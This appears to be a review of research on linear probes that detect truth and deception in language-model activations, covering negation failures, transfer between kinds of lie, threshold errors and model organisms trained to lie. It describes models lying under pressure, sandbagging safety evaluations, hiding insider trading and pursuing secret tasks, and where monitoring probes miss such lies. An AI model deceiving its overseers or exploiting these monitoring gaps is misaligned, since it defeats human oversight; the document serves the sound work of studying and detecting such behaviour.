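Most truth probes work on statements that the model only reads, whereas a refusal probe can be checked against the model's reply. To train a truth probe, researchers give a model sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", record the activations at the end of each one, and fit the probe to separate the true sentences from the false ones. These probes are often more than 90% accurate on simple facts, but it is harder to establish which property they detect.

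### Truth, belief and common assertion

A high probe score could mean that a statement is true, that the model believes it, or that people commonly assert it. For statements about capital cities, the three nearly always agree. They differ for popular misconceptions, which people often repeat although they are false, and for obscure facts that the model has got wrong.

A probe used for fact-checking should detect whether a statement is true, but one used to catch a model asserting what it believes is false should detect what the model believes. A good belief probe should therefore give the wrong answer about a statement's truth wherever the model is mistaken. Even such a probe would miss some deception if models can mislead with true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested this possibility in three open models.

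In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why a probe's accuracy alone can't show that it has found a model's beliefs. An investor could forecast share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, but the forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs. Following earlier work by Harding, they set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth: the pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

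It is hard to rule out that a probe detects common assertion rather than truth, because researchers need statements whose labels are beyond dispute, and those tend to be statements that everyone accepts. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit such data equally well, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Well-documented misconceptions would help separate truth from common assertion, since many people assert them but researchers can confidently label them false.

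### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It turns each yes-no question into two texts, x⁺ answering "Yes" and x⁻ answering "No". It then subtracts each group's average activation, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

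[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0001 for a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported accuracy under the better of the two labellings, so it could not fall below 50%.

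Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have kept a correct belief even when its output was false, but the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

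A probe can also disagree with a model's output for more ordinary reasons. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes trained on labelled data with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe was 88.6% accurate, and a weighted average of the two was 90.5% accurate. The average could beat both because each did better on some questions. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and only one of the three datasets had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong.

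Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search on plain sentences and their negations in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. At one late layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect the word "not". Those figures come from a probe that was a small neural network. A linear probe could hardly separate the two groups this way, because subtracting each group's average leaves both with the same average score w·h. Still, Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the variants they tried.

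Their more general objection, which also applies to linear probes, is that a probe for popular opinion would satisfy both terms of the loss just as well as a probe for truth would, because in most pairs exactly one of the two statements is what most people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

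### Why "not" broke the early probes

Training on labelled statements did not solve the problem of negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, inventions and other topics. It was 81–83% accurate on science facts, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% on negated science facts. Adding the affirmative science facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science facts only to 53–60%.

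An accuracy well below 50% on negated statements means that the probe has learned a feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that this feature may be "close association". Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false.

A little algebra shows how this can produce below-chance accuracy. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product τn is then +1 whenever the city and country belong together. Suppose the relevant part of the activation is

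h = τg + τn·a,

where g is a general truth direction and a is an association direction. Among affirmative statements the difference in means is 2(g + a), and among negated ones it is 2(g − a). A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore separates the negated ones by an amount proportional to

(g + a)·(g − a) = |g|² − |a|².

The probe scores false negated statements above true ones if a is longer than g, and ranks them correctly if g is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives the direction 2g, because the association terms cancel.

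*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured two truth directions in Llama 3.1 8B, following a two-dimensional account of truth by Bürger and colleagues. One direction is general, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. At layer 7 of 32, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. In layers 4–10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The two directions explained equal shares of the variance at layer 12. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and a probe trained on the same affirmative statements also worked well on negated ones.

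Early layers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of their model. Their model was also older, their probe was nonlinear, and some of their training statements were ambiguous.

### What Marks and Tegmark established

Marks and Tegmark studied probes in three LLaMA-2 models, using deliberately simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" could tell true Spanish translations from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Shared wording or subject matter can hardly explain this transfer. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, where number statements clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

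To test whether their probes detect only how probable a text is, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. This tendency is clearest in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. For negated translations, the correlation between probability and truth was −0.89. A probe that classifies such statements correctly is detecting more than probability. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't tell whether their probes detect what is true or what is "commonly believed", because all their statements are uncontroversial.

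They also tested causality by shifting the activations along a probe's direction while the model judged whether a Spanish translation was true or false. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
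|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference in means usually changed the model's answers more than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate as probes. Although the direction in the last row was never meant to represent truth, it also changed the answers a good deal, perhaps because probability and truth correlate at 0.95 in these translations. Repeating the test on negated statements would separate probability from truth better.

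Probes detect a distinction between true and false statements that the model learned in training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.50–0.58 for probes trained on a Llama model with random weights, and 1.0 for probes trained on the same model with its real weights.

Probes transfer less well when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. So the activations held information that the first probe missed. Even 0.82 is modest, but they did not check whether the model could tell which of these statements were true. If it couldn't, its activations would have contained little for a belief probe to detect.

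### The truthfulness spectrum

Some researchers have reported truth probes that transfer widely, and others have reported probes that almost completely fail to transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both are right because activation space contains some truth directions that work for all kinds of truth, some that work for several kinds, and some that work for only one.

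They tested this mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, with statements of five types:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level".
- Logical: "99 < 100".
- Fictional: "Peter Pan can fly".
- Ethical: a verdict that some described action is or isn't wrong.

The researchers added two datasets on lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's. In the honest comparisons, the expert preferred the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. They also used existing tests of insider trading,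 deliberate underperformance and role-played lying, and the five truth types transferred to most of these.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | The same dataset, held-out examples | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| The truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
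| All datasets together | Each dataset | close to the best single-dataset probe |

Transfer among the five types is impressive, even though Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best among them. The two failures are harder to interpret. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model might revise its belief after reading it, and a belief probe should then give the new answer a high score. Ying and colleagues got similar results using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The new answers to those questions are false, so the probes do fail to detect truth, though they may still be detecting belief.

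The expectation-inverted labels count true statements as lies, so a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the user's request would have an AUROC of 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither. It is also debatable whether a model is lying when it says something true after being asked to be dishonest.

The success of joint training shows that one weighted sum can detect truth in every dataset. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists, but joint training can also combine unrelated directions, as it did in the worked example with datasets A and B. They themselves suggest that their general directions may be such combinations. A direction that is general in a stronger sense should also work on a kind of lie left out of training. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored only 0.62 on sycophantic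 lying, though they scored 0.74 in the base version of the model, before chat training.

Ying and colleagues used concept erasure to test directly for directions that differ in how many datasets they work on. They repeatedly removed a probe's direction and retrained, as Boxo and colleagues did for deceptive arguments, but on all the datasets together. Five rounds gave five directions at right angles to each other, all accurate across the datasets. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets and trained probes on each dataset separately. Each of these probes was accurate on its own dataset and near chance on the others.

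Another test erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one type of truth. Probes trained on the remaining types still classified their own data perfectly, but they now transferred to some types and failed on others. Different types therefore share different, overlapping sets of directions.

This is good evidence that readable directions of different breadth coexist, but weaker evidence that the narrow ones represent kinds of truth. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements, so a direction that separates true from false in only one dataset may reflect how Gemini phrased the false ones. For the broad directions, the transfer among the five types seems more convincing than joint training, because it required probes to work on types they weren't trained on.

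Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes. The ordinary cosine between their definitional and empirical probes was near zero, even though one transferred almost perfectly to the other. They weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a near-perfect probe must also do well. But it does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

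Steering had small effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding narrow directions raised the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds by about 5%. Adding the general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. All the test questions were factual, which favours directions found in factual data.

### Can any probe capture truth?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe could ever capture truth in general. The argument follows a theorem that Alfred Tarski proved in 1933, which Wikipedia's *Undefinability theorem* states informally as "arithmetical truth cannot be defined in arithmetic". Suppose a language had a predicate T that held of exactly its true sentences. If the language is rich enough, it also has a sentence λ that is true exactly when T does not hold of λ. But T holds of λ exactly when λ is true, which is a contradiction.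 Jansma puts a probe in the place of T and considers this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

Whether the sentence is true or false, the probe scores it as the opposite.

The argument depends on being able to describe the probe in English. A sentence can do this by specifying the model, layer, weights and threshold, and it then makes a definite claim about the output of a program.

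Jansma's argument also requires the sentence to be true or false. Anyone can settle which it is by running the probe and checking the output. This differs from the classic liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which many philosophers deny is either true or false. Jansma calls the result a paradox, but it is a guaranteed mistake by the probe.

The probe must also return TRUE or FALSE for every sentence. A probe that could abstain would avoid the problem, since the liar sentence would then be false and the probe would have made no error. But if the probe abstains on a revised sentence, "The probe does not score this sentence TRUE", that sentence is true and the probe has missed it, which is a milder failure. So a probe could in principle be right whenever it gives a verdict, but it could not give a verdict on every sentence. Jansma also considers scores between 0 and 1. The ordinary liar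 sentence can then consistently score ½, but the problem returns with "This sentence scores below 0.5".

Finally, the argument requires the probe's target to be truth, and this requirement limits its relevance to monitoring the most. Suppose a probe detects belief perfectly, and the model does not believe Jansma's sentence. The probe returns FALSE, which makes the sentence true. The probe is still correct, because the model does not believe this true sentence. For the same reason, the argument does not apply to a probe for what people commonly assert.

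The argument rules out a probe that classifies every English sentence as true or false without error. It does not depend on truth being represented as a direction, as Jansma acknowledges by allowing the probe to be non-linear. It also applies to a human fact-checker, who cannot correctly mark the sentence "This fact-checker will mark this sentence false" as either true or false.

No contradiction arises for ordinary statements, which don't mention the probe. A lookup table could classify a finite list of statements about cities perfectly, and the argument doesn't rule out a linear probe doing as well. Jansma agrees that truth probes remain useful, and compares them to mathematics, which continued despite Tarski's theorem. He also trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B. Its scores on self-referring paradoxes were erratic, but the model had no information about the probe those sentences described.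 The probe's mistakes on the 36 ordinary test sentences matter more for practical use. It classified 94% of these sentences correctly, and the ones it got wrong were all arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

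## Deception on instruction or under pressure

A lie is the model's own assertion, unlike most of the statements researchers use to train truth probes. To study lies, researchers instruct a model to deceive, or place it in a situation where honesty is a disadvantage, and compare its activations with those from honest responses.

### What counts as a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by someone who believes it to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts anything the model asserts but believes to be false as a lie, even if it is true. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead.

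Both definitions exclude errors, so a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it believes this isn't lying. Role-play is harder to classify. A model playing a flat-earther says false things, but Cooney and colleagues warn that some role-play prompts may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying either.

True statements can deceive as effectively as lies. A car dealer who answers a question about past accidents with "It passed its inspection last month" may have said nothing false. Berger found that some models reliably deceive in this way, particularly when the prompt includes examples, and that truth probes detect this kind of deception significantly less well than they detect lies.

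Labelling a response as a lie requires evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds: the response contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as the output of a software tool; the model gives the opposite answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie; or the model's training required it to learn the opposite. Cooney and colleagues used the second kind to build Varied Deception, a test made up of trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

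Such labels still contain mistakes. Liars' Bench, a public benchmark of lies told by four open models, includes multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. A model may be lying if it answers these questions correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the source questions, and it flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct and another 10% as ambiguous or without a single correct answer.

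### A probe for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probes, using Llama 3.3 70B and two training sets.

One training set uses contrasting system prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The researchers then write the start of the model's reply, using the same simple fact in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who built on this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the probe's training data excludes the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe can't learn whether the sentence ends truthfully. Only the instruction differs between the honest and deceptive examples. The other training set consists of the model's responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

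The tests used more realistic scenarios. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it flagged 95–99% of deceptive responses. The strong transfer from sentences about whales to concealed insider trading suggested that the probe had detected something general.

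The false-positive rate is less informative than it seems because the ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception. Honest responses in scenarios that invite deception are a harder test. According to *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the project, the probe gave ordinary chat far lower scores than these honest responses, so it may partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text. It also flagged honest confessions of earlier deception. The probe trained on role-playing separated honest from deceptive responses well but could not separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat, and a monitor would need to do both with one threshold.

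GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, did about as well as the best probes, although Apollo Research spent more effort improving the probes. A reader could therefore often recognise the deception in these scenarios from the text alone, so the tests can't show whether the probes would detect lies that can't be recognised from the transcript.

### An error in the threshold

Cooney and colleagues later reimplemented the probe and could reproduce its reported performance only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of the averages for ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all those responses and used the value that 1% of them exceeded.

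The difference matters when responses vary in length. Suppose 98 responses of 100 tokens all score about 0, and of two responses of five tokens, one scores 4 on every token and the other scores 5. The two short responses contribute only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, so the pooled threshold is about 0 and both exceed it, giving a false-positive rate of 2%. A threshold that flags only one response in a hundred has to lie between 4 and 5. A deceptive response with an average score of 3 would be flagged at the pooled threshold but missed at the correct one.

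It is unclear whether short responses caused the problem in the real data, but the effect went in this direction. Correcting the threshold lowered the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues give no corrected figures for insider trading or sandbagging. The correction does not affect the AUROC figures.

### One direction or many

Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 directions for deception by repeatedly removing one and training a new probe. This seems to rule out a single deception direction, which might have explained why a probe trained on instructions can detect concealed trades. However, their models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and they doubt that asking for a wrong argument elicits true deception, since the instruction shapes so much of the response.

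The count also depends on the method of removal. Suppose deceptive activations average (1,1) and honest ones (−1,−1), so that deception shifts activations along a single line. Around each average, the two entries vary independently and normally, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 4. Logistic regression gives the first entry more weight because it varies less and, with enough data, converges to the direction (4,1), with an AUROC of about 0.94. Removing that direction leaves the line through (−1,4). The class averages still differ along this line, so a second probe reaches an AUROC of about 0.70.

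The procedure has now found two directions for a single shift. Removing the difference in means, which lies along (1,1), would have made the two averages identical in one step. With thousands of entries instead of two, the cycle can continue for many rounds. A count of 100 could therefore come from one mechanism that changes many entries or from many mechanisms. To tell these apart, researchers would have to alter the directions separately and see whether they affect different behaviour.

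In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested four accounts of what probes detect in Gemma 3 models: a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone like those proposed for refusal, and a proxy for entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If lying made the model less certain of its words, a probe could score well by detecting only that uncertainty.

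Entropy explained little of the probes' performance. The correlation between probe scores and entropy was never stronger than 0.454, and correcting for entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

Kumar also rejects the claim that a single direction represents deception, because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while five or more recovered most of the signal. But every linear probe reads a single direction, and Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on unmodified data, though they failed when the style of the text changed. Some direction must therefore separate the classes almost perfectly in the unmodified data. The lower figures presumably describe a dimension chosen for another reason, such as accounting for the most variation in the activations. If so, they show only that deception isn't the most prominent difference between activations.

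Kumar's failed transfers are better evidence against one shared direction. Probes trained on one domain of deception did poorly on others, and a poor choice of layer did not explain it. The results also give little support to the subspace account, because no set of dimensions within a domain passed a test of statistical significance. They give little support to the cone account either, since a cone also spans a subspace. Kumar concludes that many features carry the signal together, each too weak to reach significance alone.

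Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, forgery and white lies, and compared the probes' scores on the same responses. The probes fell into four groups. Scores correlated strongly within one group of six, while the counterfeiting probe was in a group by itself. This suggests that a few directions cover many types of deception, at least in Gemma 2 9B.

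### Transfer between kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find which training choices matter most. They varied the pair of system prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Facts in the training data | 2.5% |
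| Tokens | 0.6% |

The system prompts explained 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. A simpler reading is that the prompts had to determine what the probe learned, whether or not that was intent, because the same facts appear in both classes and only the prompts distinguish positive examples from negative ones. The percentages also depend on the range of options for each choice. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of prompts, some about behaviour that isn't deceptive, but tried only three layers in Gemma.

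They propose matching each probe to a type of deception. Across ten datasets, the default prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single best probe, which they chose using separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the deception-type probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because they chose after seeing the test results.

The largest gain came on a dataset in which models face pressure to deny facts they know. The default probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and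 colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether someone could pick the right probe in advance by generating a new test set for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the default for 12 types but was among the best three for only eight. Several probes did well on types other than their own, so some of the gain probably comes from prompts that are better in general.

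Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe on these more varied prompts and tested it on Varied Deception across 31 models. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original prompts. Accuracy rose in some models, such as Qwen 3.6 27B (from 0.84 to 0.92), and fell in others, such as Qwen 3.5 27B (from 0.95 to 0.82). Because they used one probe for every kind of lie, the result is evidence against using these prompts to build a universal detector, but not against matching.

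In August 2026, a test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters found much worse transfer. It used three of the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. Mean AUROC was 0.88–0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset and 0.468 on the other datasets. Of the 30 transfers, 19 were no worse than chance, but some of the rest ranked examples backwards. For example, probes trained on role-playing scored 0.157–0.273 on sandbagging in all five models.

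A reversal that consistent means the probes had learned something whose relation to deception flips between the datasets, much as association flips with negation in truth probes. Format is a plausible explanation, since the role-playing data are free dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Also, Llama 3.3 70B had written the responses, and the small models only read them. A small model's activations may not show that a larger model was lying, so the results don't contradict those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on the 70B model itself.

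Lies told by the probed model itself can also produce reversals. Moustafa and colleagues' logistic regression probes averaged 0.47 on four kinds of lie in a Mistral model, but scores differed greatly between the kinds. At the deeper of two layers, the probes scored 0.84 when the model pretended to have some property, such as being human, and 0.13 when it denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

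Other researchers report much better transfer. *Rift* (2026) gives a mean AUROC of 0.873 for probes tested on lies elicited in a different way from those in training, within the same family of models. A probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the responses were matched for length. The perfect scores show that the probe doesn't depend on English vocabulary, but they are weaker evidence that it would detect other kinds of deception, because a lie in another language may still be the same kind of lie.

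Breadth of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 varied transcripts. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting the actions of AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task, as instructed. Their probes also detected lies that open models told under pressure about politically sensitive topics. But their most powerful probe is a small neural network that combines information from many layers and tokens, so its success is not evidence that a single direction represents deception.

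### Lies without an instruction

Most of these training sets contain an instruction to deceive, but a deployed model that lies will usually have no such instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two settings in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a true fact and asked a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

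| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes transferred well between instructed and spontaneous deception in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed. One likely reason is that a probe trained on the instructed set can detect the instruction instead of the deception, and spontaneous examples contain no instruction. Probes that had to distinguish invention from omission transferred less well. After training on instructed examples, they made no mistakes on the instructed set but recognised only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

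The difference-in-means directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The directions therefore share a substantial component, but the design of the comparison made similarity more likely. The same model wrote the scenarios for both sets, and the prompts had the same structure, so the settings differed far less than, for example, role-playing and multiple-choice sandbagging do.

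Steering reversed the advantage. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction raised the responses' average rating for invention from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, although deception was easier to detect at other positions. A probe for spontaneous deception at that last token had a balanced accuracy of just 0.53.

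Subtracting the instructed invention direction made the model honest in 97% of the spontaneous scenarios where it had invented something. Subtracting the spontaneous invention direction did so in 86%, and subtracting random directions in 35%. The gap is large, but there were few such scenarios, and the 35% figure shows how easily almost any disturbance can stop this model from inventing an answer.

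### Selecting the components that transfer

If narrow probes fail because they rely on accidental features of their training data, limiting what a probe can read might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the 100 leading principal components, or main axes of variation, of the model's activations on role-playing data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They then looked for a small subset on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer to other data.

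To test whether such a subset exists, they added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC on held-out examples rose by 0.22 for insider-trading reports and 0.23 for sandbagging, close to the performance of probes trained on the target data. The components that an ordinary role-playing probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred.

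This search can't be used as a remedy because it needs labelled target data, and anyone who has those could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring training examples and rate how well the contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 components with the top rating.

| Probe trained on role-playing | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
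|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On a third dataset the ordinary probe already did well, which left little to improve. The method is promising but not established, because only two tests were informative and both used the same model and training set. The ordinary probe's score also differs between studies. When trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, it had an AUROC of 0.606 in Yoo and Skapars's study but 0.157 in the August 2026 test, which used the same model and datasets. Yoo and Skapars read a deeper layer, which may explain some of the difference.

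### Persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, choose the subspace before seeing any lies from the test datasets. They had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer questions in the role of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. Averaging the activations for each character gives one vector per persona. The leading principal components of these vectors, u₁, u₂ and u₃, then serve as coordinates. A probe no longer reads the whole activation h, only three numbers:

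(u₁·h, u₂·h, u₃·h).

A probe given so little information is less able to rely on accidental features of a dataset, but it also loses details that would have helped. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, while performance within some datasets fell. The difference between the average deceptive and average honest persona also worked moderately well as a probe without further training.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, rebuilt that difference direction for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on Liars' Bench. On the questions where the model denies hazardous knowledge, its AUROC was 0.148, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The original deceptive personas all lie by controlling what they disclose, and none pretends not to know something. Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that falsely deny knowledge and six honest counterparts.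 In three of the four models, the direction built from this wider set transferred better at the middle layers than probes trained on a single dataset. However, adding these roles improved on the original set no more than adding random roles did.

The new direction ranked false denials better mainly because it responded to the words of a denial. In this dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowledge, so checking whether a response contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated 78 lies and 112 honest responses that all consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these responses, no persona direction at Llama's middle layer did better than random directions can.

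To tell a lie from an honest denial with the same wording, a probe has to detect whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues compared activations on 60 questions that the model could answer with those on 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same scripted denials. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. The direction may partly reflect the questions themselves, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

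In all four models, the sum of this knowledge direction and the persona direction ranked lies above honest answers more reliably on average than a conventional instruction-trained probe at the same depth, though both methods were close to chance in Qwen. The six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared still miss too many lies to serve as a usable alarm. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, every detector missed more than half of the lies in every model.

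## Lies trained into a model

A model that learned to lie during training can do so without any instruction or pressure in the prompt. A probe that works by detecting such an instruction would miss these lies, and a person reading the transcript may see nothing wrong. Trained lies are also closer to the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a capable model acquires a hidden goal during training and lies to protect it. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, point out that researchers have no real examples of such a model to test detectors on. Researchers instead use "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour.

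### Lie, sincere belief or reflex

A model trained to say something false may not be lying when it says it. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue. But training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. A lie detector should give a low score in the last two cases, so a tester who labels them as lies will count correct scores as errors.

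A probe's high score can also be misleading. *When LLMs Learn to Be Consistently Wrong* reports that fine-tuning models on incorrect answers quickly produced a form of dishonesty that linear probes could detect even in early layers. The probes clearly detected an effect of the fine-tuning, but it may not have been lying, because the models may no longer have believed the correct answers.

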